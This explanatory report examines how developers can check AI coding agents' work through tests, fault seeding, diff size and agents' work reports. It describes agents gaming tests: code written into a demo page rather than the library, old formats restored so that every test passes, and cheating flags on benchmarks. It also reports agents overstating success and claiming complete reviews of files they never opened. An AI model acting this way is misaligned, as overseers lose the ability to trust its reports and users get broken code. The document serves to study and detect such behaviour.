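Some tests pass because they check almost nothing. A test for the shop's returns might submit a request and confirm only that a page loads, which would happen whether the shop accepted or refused the return. *Merged, Not Measured* gives a real example from the build tool Rsbuild, where Copilot rewrote a function to try to speed it up and added a test requiring it to handle 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 41 microseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

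Other tests replace part of the program with a stand-in, called a mock. This is often sensible, for example to avoid charging a real credit card. It becomes a problem when the mock replaces the part under test. If a test of the returns page uses a mock date check that approves every date, the page will work in the test even if the real date check is broken.

In another example from *Merged, Not Measured*, Copilot tried to reduce how often a program fetched the user's name for a list of branches. Its test looked up the name twice and confirmed that a stand-in had received only one call. The test never displayed a list of branches, so it couldn't show that the page made fewer requests.

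People write tests like these too. *AuraForge* (2026) examined 179 wrong verdicts from human-written and generated security tests. It classed 21 of the tests involved as vacuous, and 12 of those relied on a stand-in. Nine of the 14 vacuous checks in the generated suites came from one project that communicates with outside services, so such tests may cluster in certain kinds of software.

An agent may also make a change only to get the tests to pass. It can delete a failing test, alter the expected result, or write code that recognises the tested input and returns the required answer. There is no good general estimate of how often this happens. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) cites Yang and colleagues, who report that 20% to 36% of stronger models' runs on one benchmark were flagged for cheating, though cheating in this sense need not involve tests.

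An agent can do similar damage without hiding anything. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's cases, Claude Fable 5 had to add a single function to a Python library. It noticed two older tests failing because they expected a text format that earlier requests had changed. It restored the old format "so all tests pass" and reported that all 87 did, but this broke the format the earlier requests had asked for.

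### Tests that came with performance fixes

*Merged, Not Measured* is the most detailed study of whether tests in agents' pull requests check what the change is supposed to achieve. The researchers started with 71,677 pull requests that six agents had opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, up to October 2025. They used a text filter and language models to find likely performance fixes, then reviewed those themselves and kept 1,262 from 582 projects.

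Agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% included a test or benchmark of performance. The rest of the test changes mostly checked ordinary behaviour or updated older tests to match the new code. Changing tests made little difference to whether maintainers accepted a fix. They merged 55% of the decided fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that did not.

To find out whether merged fixes worked, the researchers chose 30 that changed a test and that they could build and time. They ran the same operation on the code before and after each fix, using three workload sizes and running each version 12 times per size. To count as working, a fix had to make the largest workload run at least 5% faster, by a statistically clear margin, and reach any speed-up its description claimed.

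Eighteen of the 30 fixes met this standard, and three made the code faster but by less than claimed. The other nine had no significant benefit or made the code slower. The tests would not have shown which fixes worked. They ran on the old code for 28 of the fixes and passed in 17 of those cases. The tests failed because of the old code's performance for only two of the 30 fixes.

The tests often missed changes in the program's results as well. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In the Java library java-util, for example, a fix that made a search faster also left it unable to find a key that had been added in descending order. The project later corrected the error.

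The researchers picked these 30 fixes partly because they were practical to measure, so nine in 30 is not an estimate of the rate across all agents' performance work. It does show that a change meant to speed up code can pass its tests and be merged without making the code faster.

### Running the test on the old code

The easiest way to check a new test is to run it on both the old and new code, to confirm that it is a fail-to-pass test. This takes one extra run and would have caught the problem with the Rsbuild test. The reason for the failure also matters, since a test of a new function will fail on the old code simply because the function doesn't exist.

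Checking that the agent's test fails before the change and passes afterwards does not catch a misreading shared by the code and the test. The shop had no code for returns before the agent's change, so the test would fail then and pass afterwards, even though its expected date is wrong.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured how well agent-written tests separate good patches from bad ones. They had agents write tests for 619 real software issues and ran the tests on 82,579 patches that various agents had produced. A patch counted as correct if it passed the issue's official tests. These are the three configurations that most often handled every patch correctly:

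| Model writing the tests | Tests fail on old code and pass on reference fix | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is a strict standard because an average issue had about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches, and a single mistake ruled the issue out. The researchers had also removed issues that agents could easily write tests for. The middle columns are more useful to a developer who has one patch to judge.

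With Claude Opus 5's tests, 66.8% of correct patches passed, compared with at most 14.1% of incorrect ones. A pass was therefore good evidence that a patch was correct, multiplying the odds by about 4.7. A failure was weaker evidence than it would be with a carefully screened test suite, because a third of the correct patches did not pass. It cut the odds to about 0.4 times their previous value, whereas a failure in METR's study cut the odds of acceptance to about an eighth. A developer who automatically discards work that fails an agent's tests will lose many good changes.

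A pass looks much more informative here than in Cuadron and Gupta's data, but the two studies measure different things. Lu and colleagues ran each set of tests on patches from many other attempts. Those patches often would not share the test writer's misreading, and nobody had revised them to pass the tests. Agent-written tests are probably more useful for checking somebody else's code than the code they came with.

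One issue concerned the web server Caddy, which could not start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted an incorrect patch. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue didn't specify either point, so the different results are partly due to an incomplete request.

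### Breaking the code on purpose

A developer can check the tests by fault seeding, which means deliberately breaking the code and seeing whether at least one test fails. In the returns feature, they might remove the date check. If every test still passes, none of them depends on the deadline. Mutation testing automates this by making many small changes, such as swapping "less than" for "greater than", and reporting how many the tests catch.

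*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends fault seeding especially when one agent writes both the code and its tests. It also suggests having agents choose where to break the code, since they can read a large program quickly. Each experiment needs its own copy of the program, because two deliberate faults in one copy can interfere with each other.

The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study used fault seeding even though she couldn't review the source code. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. After a real failure, she had an agent fix the cause and look for similar problems elsewhere. The team of agents then recreated particular failures to confirm that the matching tests detected them. She could follow this check without understanding the code because she only needed to know what should go wrong and whether a test detected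 it.

Her checks grew mostly out of past incidents, so they might have missed dangers she hadn't encountered. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with four public security references that nobody had used to create them, and found that the checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items. This suggests that the method can build up broad coverage, though it doesn't establish that the platform was secure. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether fault seeding reduced defects.

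Fault seeding does not reveal when a test expects the wrong result. In the returns example, a mutation tool might change `< 30` to `<= 30`, which is the correct rule. The agent's test would then fail, and the tool would count the change as a caught fault. A test can therefore get a perfect mutation score while enforcing the agent's mistake.

The software that runs the checks can be faulty too. One of the operator's audits stopped running without raising an alarm. A monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform. Sion and April found that their test runner had called some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. With those failures included, the verifier's results would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. It helps to run new tests on a version known to work as well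 as on one known to be broken.

### Reviewing the expected results

The most direct way to catch a misreading is to have someone who knows the requirement review what the tests expect, which can take much less time than reading the code. An agent could list its cases in plain words, such as "delivered 1 March, returned 31 March: refuse", and the shop owner could check each one against the terms without knowing Python. The owner would also need to think about which cases are missing, which is harder.

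Sion and April propose making this review a formal step before the agent writes any code. A person would approve a list of guarantees, such as "no customer can see another customer's documents", and the evidence each one needs. The list would grow with the number of requirements rather than the amount of code. Their experiment did not test this procedure, but it gives some support for writing tests from the specification first. Those tests and the ones written after the verifier had seen the code both caught the fault in 186 cases. Only the specification-first tests caught it in another 27 cases, and only the later tests caught it in another seven. A verifier that worked from the specification first usually raised at least one open question about what the software should do.

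Writing the tests early also keeps mistakes in the code from influencing them. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which language models wrote less accurate tests and found fewer bugs when their prompts included incorrect code.

### Keeping some tests away from the agent

Even well-chosen tests lose some of their value if the agent can tailor its code to them. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft studied this with two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package of parts that other programmers can reuse. The researchers had 222 tests that checked the table's behaviour by operating a demonstration page.

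In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to these tests and produced genuine but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but could not see how the tests worked. One of these 12 agents never used the tests, and its code passed 161. In the other 11 runs, the code passed 221 or 222.

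Those 11 scores were nearly identical even though the products differed. In seven of the runs, the agent had written at least one major function, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page. The library's version was missing, or the page never used it. A programmer who installed the library would not have got the table that had seemed to pass the tests.

The researchers confirmed this with a kind of fault seeding, replacing the library's code for resizing columns with code that does nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run whose page really used the library.

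Ma and colleagues call this "building to the test". The tests were fair, since a correct library would have passed them all. In half of the runs with access to the tests, the agent was told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both runs where it received that instruction and used the tests, while Claude bypassed it only in runs without the instruction. The experiment covers two agents and one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

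Hiding the tests' source code was evidently not enough, because the agents could run the tests as often as they liked. In *The Check Becomes the Spec*, the software developer Crosley responds by withholding some of the acceptance tests from the agent and running them only at the end. Crosley also installs the finished product as a stranger would, which would have exposed the unused libraries.

If a held-back test fails, the developer has to decide how much to tell the agent. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request. On average, the share of series that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also broke older tests in more of the series. For two models, one round of naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. Sion and April suggest giving the agent the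 input and the wrong result but not the test itself. For example, the developer could report that the shop refused a return on 31 March for shoes delivered on 1 March.

### Whether reviewed tests could replace reading the code

One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought people might stop reading source code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would then treat the program as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs, as developers already do with most of the libraries they install.

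Cuadron and Gupta's results offer some support for the idea. When agent-written code had passed all its hidden tests, agents built the next feature on it almost as successfully as on human-written code, with an average difference of about one percentage point across 11 models. So code that nobody had read was a sound basis for further work, at least over a series of 20 requests. But the hidden tests came from the projects' real developers, who had already built the features. A team asking for something new has to work out comparable tests in advance.

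For the shop's returns, the tests would first have to cover the rule itself. This is manageable because the answer depends mainly on the number of days, and a computer can check every number from 0 to 60. Someone must also decide which time zone determines when 31 March ends and what happens when one order arrives in two parcels before tests can check those cases.

The tests would also have to cover everything that worked before. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, 38.5% of the first failures in a series broke only earlier behaviour, while every test for the new request passed. Agents are unlikely to find such damage on their own. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend features in several stages. After a failed stage, the agents overlooked the earlier error in 94.9% of later stages, and the tests they wrote rarely covered earlier stages.

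A developer can go beyond a list of examples with property-based testing, which means stating a rule that must always hold and having a program try thousands of generated cases. One rule for the shop might be that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. Testing this rule would catch the faulty refunds of discounted shoes if the generated orders included discounts. Further tests would need to cover attacks, slow responses and interruptions, such as a customer pressing the refund button twice.

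The tests must also exercise the product that people will use. Ma and colleagues' 222 tests treated the demonstration page as a black box, so they could not distinguish a working library from an unused one. Tests that installed the library in a separate program would have made that distinction.

Tests, however good, don't show whether code is hard to change, which is one of the faults for which METR's maintainers rejected passing patches. They also miss unwanted behaviour that appears only for an input nobody tries. The black-box approach therefore suits code that has few possible inputs, follows a rule someone can state exactly, and makes mistakes that are easy to undo. The shop could reasonably leave its date check unread, but someone should still read the code that pays out the refunds.

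## What a small diff shows

A developer can see how long a diff is before reading it. Many teams ask for short diffs on the grounds that small changes are less likely to contain errors, make errors easier to see, and are easier to undo. A change can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, a one-line change may take seconds to undo but contain an error that nobody could find by reading that line.

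### How often small changes are wrong

Small changes contain fewer errors partly because they have fewer lines. Suppose every changed line has a 1% chance of having an error, whatever the size of the change. A one-line change then has an error 1% of the time, a 100-line change about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 600-line change almost always. But a developer who needs 600 lines of new code will get about six errors whether the lines arrive in one change or in a hundred. Keeping changes small reduces that total only if small changes have fewer errors per line.

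In 2000, Audris Mockus and David Weiss of Bell Labs used detailed records of every change to telephone switch software to predict which changes would cause failures. Their predictions were based on the size of the change, how many parts of the system it touched and how experienced the programmer was. This approach became known as change-level defect prediction. In 2013, Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues applied it to 11 open-source and commercial projects. Their models, which used size as one of several measures, classified 68% of changes correctly and identified 64% of those that introduced a defect.

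In a 2005 study of small changes to a telephone switch's software, Ranjith Purushothaman and Dewayne Perry found that fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced a fault, while nearly 40% of the changes meant to fix a fault led to further faults. The purpose of a change can therefore matter as much as its length. Even a rate close to 4% would be high for a single line, since a 100-line change with the same rate per line would contain about four errors.

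People wrote all of these changes, but agents can get small tasks wrong too. The reference fixes in METR's study were only about 17 lines long, yet maintainers rejected many of the agents' patches that passed the tests, some because they didn't work. Agents also seem to make fewer very small changes than people do. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that commits adding one to five lines made up a 36% smaller share of AI-assisted commits than of human ones.

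### Whether errors are easier to see

The best-known figures on review size come from Smart Bear, a company that sold a code review tool. In its 2006 study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, reviewers found fewer defects per line in longer changes, and the company recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. But the longer changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with, for example if they renamed something in hundreds of places.

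*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises two later studies of human code. In 2015, Bosu and colleagues found that a smaller share of review comments at Microsoft was useful when a change touched more files. In 2014, Beller and colleagues found that larger changes received more corrections during review in one of the two open-source projects they studied. Both can be true, because a reviewer may find more problems in a large change and still miss a larger share of them. Neither result shows what share of the problems reviewers missed.

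Small diffs should help reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer can follow every path through 30 lines of code and think about unusual inputs, which is hardly possible with 3,000. But this applies only to errors in the changed lines, and only if the reviewer reads them carefully instead of approving the diff at a glance because it is short.

### Whether a small change is easier to undo

Version control records every merged change, so a developer can undo one with a single command, called a revert. This works cleanly as long as no later change has altered the same lines, which is more likely when the original change is small. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests by agents were more prone to merge conflicts, which happen when two changes alter the same code and someone has to reconcile them. This evidence is indirect because the study examined merges rather than reverts,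 but a revert can conflict for the same reason.

Restoring the code doesn't always repair the damage. Suppose the shop deletes the records of customers who haven't ordered for ten years, and an agent changes the 10 to a 1. The code will then also delete customers who last ordered between one and ten years ago. Reverting the line takes seconds, but the shop will have to recover those records from a backup, if it has one.

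Even a large change can be easy to switch off. InfoQ (2026) describes how engineers at the software company Rootly put every significant feature behind a feature flag, a setting that turns it on or off without another change to the code. They merge the feature turned off, then turn it on for their own team, then for a few customers, then for 10% and finally for everyone. They consider the "blast radius", meaning how much a failed change would affect, a more useful signal than the size of the diff. This is one company's account of its practice, with no comparison of failure rates.

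Research on changes that developers did undo provides little information about size. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues studied reverted agent changes in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (MSR conference, 2026). The most common causes were unintended side effects and overengineering, at 22.3%, followed by code that did the wrong thing, at 22.1%. Reverts are also an imperfect measure of errors. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that developers may remove code because they are redesigning that part of the program.

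### Why studies disagree about size and merging

Several research groups have asked whether people accept agents' small pull requests more often than large ones. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents made to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The projects merged 71% of them, and the unmerged ones tended to be larger.

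They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every possible pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request. The delta is the share of pairs in which the merged one has the higher value, minus the share in which the unmerged one does. It was −0.17 for the number of changed lines. If no pairs tied, the unmerged pull request had more changed lines in 58.5% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The delta was −0.10 for the number of files and −0.24 for the number of failed automated checks, so failed checks distinguished the two groups better than size did.

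The paper also states that each additional changed line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%. But its regression coefficient, −0.0000028 per line, implies that 1,000 additional lines would lower the odds by only about 0.3%.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, reached a different result from the same collection of agent pull requests. They compared 31,268 agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones, leaving out those still open. Projects had merged 76.8% of the agent pull requests and 82.8% of the human ones. The median agent pull request changed 90 lines, and the median human one changed 88. In a regression that included commits, files and directories, the number of files and the number of directories had no significant association with merging. Each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging.

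Differences in method may explain why these results differ. Ehsani and colleagues counted the 2,328 open pull requests as unmerged, and these make up about a quarter of their unmerged group. If large changes wait longer for a decision, counting open pull requests as unmerged would widen the difference in size. Pham and Ghaleb's regression controls for the number of commits. Larger pull requests probably tend to have more commits, so part of any effect of size would be attributed to commits instead. The regression also leaves out changed lines, which showed a clearer difference than files in the other study. The difference in files was slight (a delta of −0.10), so it isn't surprising that one analysis detected a relationship and the other did not.

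The mix of agents could also make the size of a change appear to matter even if no reviewer cared about it. OpenAI's Codex opened about 65% of the pull requests in Ehsani and colleagues' sample, and projects merged 83% of those, compared with 43% of GitHub Copilot's. If Codex happened to make smaller changes, small pull requests could have a higher merge rate simply because more of them came from Codex. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) shows how large such distortions can be. In its analysis of 71,677 agent pull requests, a gap associated with co-authorship went from −21.8 to +23.7 percentage points when the researchers left out Codex.

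In *The Dose Makes the Agent* (2026), Destefanis and colleagues used a dose-response analysis to study how merging and friction in review vary with the size of a change. According to Farrag, they found a negative relationship between size and merging for every agent. The mix of agents is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, and large changes are probably somewhat less likely to be merged.

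The number of commits is harder to interpret. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate models for three agents. An additional commit roughly doubled the odds of a merge for Copilot and raised them by about half for Codex, but lowered them by about 7% for Devin. A pull request can gain commits because the task was large or because the agent corrected its work after a review, and those two reasons could easily have opposite effects on the odds of a merge.

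### Acceptance and correctness

Even if small changes were much more likely to be merged, that wouldn't show that they are more often correct. Ehsani and colleagues read 562 rejected pull requests to find out why they were rejected. In 228 cases, nobody had meaningfully engaged with the change, and in another 142 it duplicated other work. Automated builds or tests had failed in 99. Reviewers had found the code incorrect or incomplete in only 34. About two-thirds of the rejections therefore came from neglect or duplication, which are not evidence of whether the code worked.

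Reviewers may reject a large diff because they don't have the patience to review it. One maintainer turned down a pull request with the comment "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs", though the code may have been good. Harder tasks also tend to need larger diffs. Correcting a sentence in a manual usually takes fewer lines than speeding up a database, and there is less to get wrong. Projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements.

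Whether a pull request is merged appears to depend much more on who submitted it than on its size. Yoshioka and colleagues tried to predict merges from 64 features of each pull request. For agents' pull requests, submitter features accounted for 76% of their model's explanatory power, and size and commit features for only about 4%. The same account submitted and merged 78% of the agents' merged pull requests, compared with 58% of the human ones, and there is often no record of a second opinion on such merges.

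Acceptance also depends on the project. For the performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*, the best predictor of a merge was how the project had treated agents' earlier pull requests. Fixes that removed code also fared better than fixes that added it, which suggests that reviewers care about something total length doesn't capture. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) describes changes that touched several files, and so looked risky, but went through quickly because they were routine in that project.

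Some pull requests are merged too quickly for anyone to have evaluated the code in that time. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. The developers may have read some of that code earlier, though.

Merged code doesn't always last, either. Pham and Ghaleb found that projects later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.1% of those that people had added. Among the removed items, half of those added by agents were gone within three days, and half of those added by people within 34 days. Pham and Ghaleb think this may be because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly, so early removal doesn't prove that the code was wrong.

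### One line that breaks something elsewhere

A diff doesn't show the other code that depends on the changed lines. Suppose customers complain that cancelled orders clutter their order history. The shop's program has a shared function for looking up orders, `find_orders(customer, include_cancelled=True)`. `True` is the default, the value the function uses when the calling code doesn't specify one. The agent changes the default to `False`.

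The diff removes one line and adds one. It does exactly what the customers wanted, and the order-history page now looks right. But three parts of the program call the function:

| Code that calls the function | Specifies the setting? | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-history page | No | Lists cancelled orders | Leaves them out, as requested |
| Nightly refund program | No | Finds cancelled orders and refunds them | Finds none and refunds nobody |
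| Sales report | Yes, as `False` | Leaves out cancelled orders | Leaves out cancelled orders |

The refund program finds nothing to refund, which is normal on a quiet night, so it doesn't crash. Its test still passes because the test uses a mock list of orders instead of the real function. The shop learns about the missed refunds when customers ask where their money is.

The agent could have left the default alone and made the order-history page pass `include_cancelled=False`. That diff would also be one line long, so length gives no reason to prefer either, but it would affect only one page. The developer could have found this difference by listing every place that calls the function and checking what each one relies on. That takes a few minutes here, but longer when there are hundreds of calls, and a search can miss calls that the program assembles as it runs.

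Tests that run the whole product can catch this kind of error. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 53 tasks from SGLang, a program that runs language models and answers users' requests. For 19 of the tasks, the hidden tests included end-to-end tests, which start the real server and use it as a customer would. Eleven models attempted each of these 19 tasks three times, for 627 attempts in all. Of these, 45.9% passed every test, while 69.4% would have passed without the end-to-end tests. In one task, adding support for a new model called Gemma 4, 16 of the 33 patches passed every other test but failed on the live server.

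Removing any tests makes a test suite easier to pass, so the researchers also compared removing end-to-end tests with removing an equal number of other tests, on the 12 tasks where this was possible. Removing the end-to-end tests let an average of 16 more patches pass, compared with 8 for the other tests. The difference in pass rates was about two percentage points, and its uncertainty range included zero. The advantage of end-to-end tests over an equal number of other tests is therefore less certain than the 23-point gap suggests. Most of the code changes were also large, so the results concern system-wide effects rather than short diffs in particular.

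### Work that is missing from the diff

Leaving something out makes a diff smaller. The shop's agent didn't remove addresses after sending its back-in-stock emails, so its diff was smaller than a complete one would have been, and a developer who prefers small diffs would have preferred the wrong version.

Williams and colleagues measured how many lines short agents' patches fell of the real developers' solutions, which changed a median of 553 lines across seven files. They counted the missing lines file by file, using each model's first run. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's 10 failed patches, the median shortfall was 651 lines, compared with 69 for its 43 passing patches. For Claude Opus 5, the medians were 356 and 64. Failed patches had the larger median shortfall for all 11 models.

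This is probably partly because the failed and passing patches are for different tasks, and there is more to leave out when the real solution is 2,000 lines long. A shorter patch may also be a better solution to the same problem, and a line count can't show which piece of work is missing. But these figures are a reason to distrust a short diff on a large task. A developer has no finished solution to compare the diff with, but can compare it with the plan or with a list of files that the change should touch, as in Eun and colleagues' contracts.

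Reviewers sometimes notice existing code that a change should have used or taken into account. Farrag studied 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects, written between December 2024 and September 2026. A program looked up the names in each comment and found that 6.5% of the comments referred to existing code that the pull request had not changed. In one case, an agent had changed a file called `swapParent.ts`, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was already in another file, so the reviewer would not have learned about it from the diff.

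Names can match by coincidence, but only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched when Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size. In a checked sample of comments on agents' pull requests, about 82% of the references the program reported were right, and it found about 59% of the real ones. Correcting for both wrong and missed references would raise the share from 6.5% to roughly 9% (6.5 × 0.82 ÷ 0.59), though the estimate of missed references rests on few cases.

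These comments were more common in larger projects. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment mentioned outside code rose by 35%, with most of the rise between small and medium-sized projects. Pull requests written by people showed a similar pattern. A larger project has more existing code that a change could reuse or break, and also more code for reviewers to mention.

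Farrag's figure isn't an error rate, because some comments only mention other code in passing, and a reviewer who recommends an existing function may be improving code that already works. It also can't include code outside the diff that reviewers should have mentioned but didn't think of, such as the shop's refund program.

### Splitting 600 lines into six diffs

Suppose an agent has to write 600 lines and will make six errors in them. If the developer asks for six diffs of 100 lines instead of one large diff, each will contain one error on average. If the errors are spread at random, each diff has about a one-in-three chance of containing none ((5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33), so about two of the six will be free of errors. Each small diff is more likely to be free of errors than the large one, but together they still contain six errors.

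Splitting the work reduces the errors that get through only if it changes how many the agent makes or how many the reviewers catch. The catch rates here are invented:

| How the developer reviews the 600 lines | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One diff, catching 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Six diffs, still catching 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Six diffs, catching 70% | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Six diffs, catching 70%, plus two new errors in how the pieces fit together that nobody catches | 4.2 | 3.8 |

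Reviewers would quite plausibly catch more errors in smaller diffs. They can concentrate on one purpose at a time and take a break between diffs, and the Cisco figures suggest that they find more per line in short changes. Yoshioka and colleagues recommend giving agents smaller tasks for this reason. But none of these researchers split half of a set of changes and compared how many errors reviewers missed in each half, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

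Splitting a change can also prevent errors if the developer reviews each piece before the agent starts the next. The developer can then correct a misunderstanding in the first 100 lines before the agent writes the other 500. This may be part of why the developers Kumar and colleagues watched did better when they worked in steps. Splitting a finished 600-line change into six pieces doesn't prevent these errors, because the agent has already built later code on any early mistake.

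A drawback of small diffs is that nobody may look at the whole change. Suppose the shop's discount feature arrives in six diffs. The first saves each customer's email address exactly as typed. The fourth checks whether a customer has already used a code, but converts the address to lower case before searching the saved records. Either approach is reasonable on its own, but together they let a customer who types a capital letter in their address reuse the code indefinitely, because the search never finds their record. Six diffs have 15 possible pairs, and a reviewer who reads one diff at a time may not compare any of them.

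Splitting a change also takes time. Chen and Stratton found that pull requests took an average of 10.48 days. At that rate, six pull requests that each had to wait for the previous one would take about 63 days, although smaller ones would presumably move faster. The main code also has to keep working while the feature is unfinished, so the shop would need to hide the discount box until the sixth diff is merged.

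A developer can recover some of the overall view by reading the combined diff at the end, when most of the code is already familiar. It also helps to run an end-to-end test. One that places two orders from an address with a capital letter, using the same discount code both times, would expose the mismatch that six separate reviews missed.

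## Skimming the agent's summary and explanations

A developer can skim an agent's work report in seconds, and the agent's stated reasons, function names and diagrams take little longer. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that a quick look would reveal any serious problem. Skimming also works only if the agent's account is true.

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to stop refunding customers more than they paid for discounted shoes. The agent changes the refund page, adds a function called `amount_customer_paid` and reports, "Refunds now use the price the customer actually paid. All tests pass." The refund page now uses the right price, but the nightly program that refunds cancelled orders has its own calculation, which still starts from the list price. The report and the function's name match the diff, but none of the three shows this second calculation.

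The report and the code change agree because they come from the same agent. The agent assumed that the shop calculates refunds in one place, so it changed one place and reported that it had fixed refunds. An agent's report, like its own tests, is therefore not independent evidence. It can still save time by explaining what a change is for, but developers who know the code may not want much more. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), another version of Kumar and colleagues' study, participants ranked detailed explanations as the agent's least important feature and asked for them in only 16% of their follow-up prompts.

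### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled conversations from a collection of real exchanges between developers and agents working on public projects. They took one work report from each conversation and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

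"Unfaithful" here covers both claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records can support, so an unfaithful claim may still be true. A missing test doesn't by itself make a claim unfaithful. Some of the errors were minor, such as a report that described a list with "infinite scroll" when the agent had built a "Load more" button.

The 37% is the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim, not the share of changes that were wrong. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful was much lower, about one in five, judging by figures from a later test on 409 of the reports. A typical report made five or six checkable claims, so a developer can usually trust any one of them, but trusting the whole report will mislead them more than a third of the time. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, and results for company projects may differ.

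### Claims that users disputed

To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of cases, in which a user disputed a claim and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. They classified 339 of these claims. Some fit more than one category:

| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Reporting "Done" after sending the work to the wrong copy of the project |
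| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Counting 14 to-do files when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Calling a new version healthy after a check on the old one |

In one case, a user reported that missing database tables were making a server fail. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The calls were in the code, so a developer who compared the report with the diff would have found that they matched. But the same errors came back when the user restarted the server, and the agent only then examined the routine. The routine discarded any block of database instructions that began with a comment, and every block did, so it created no tables.

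Handling a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (the medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes). These figures include finishing or repairing the work, some of which the user would have needed anyway, but exclude the time users spent reading and thinking.

The table includes only claims where a user noticed a problem and the agent conceded it, so the percentages don't describe agents' reports in general. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, about a related study of visible corrections, that a user who silently accepts a false claim of completion, or discovers the defect later, may never appear in such data. Overstated success may be so common in the table partly because users notice when something they were promised doesn't work.

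### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each task's files contained one to four planted defects and fit within the model's context window, so the agent could have read them all.

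They then used the recorded tool output to find out which files the agent had opened. Their standard was lenient, because seeing a single line unique to a file was enough. Even so, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs:

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
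| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent falsely claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, even though the prompts had asked agents to report the scope of their review.

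A developer who skims such a report and finds no admission that the review was incomplete learns very little. The agent had opened every file in 37% of the 988 runs without an admission, compared with 32% of all runs. Even a reader who noticed every admission would have caught only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews.

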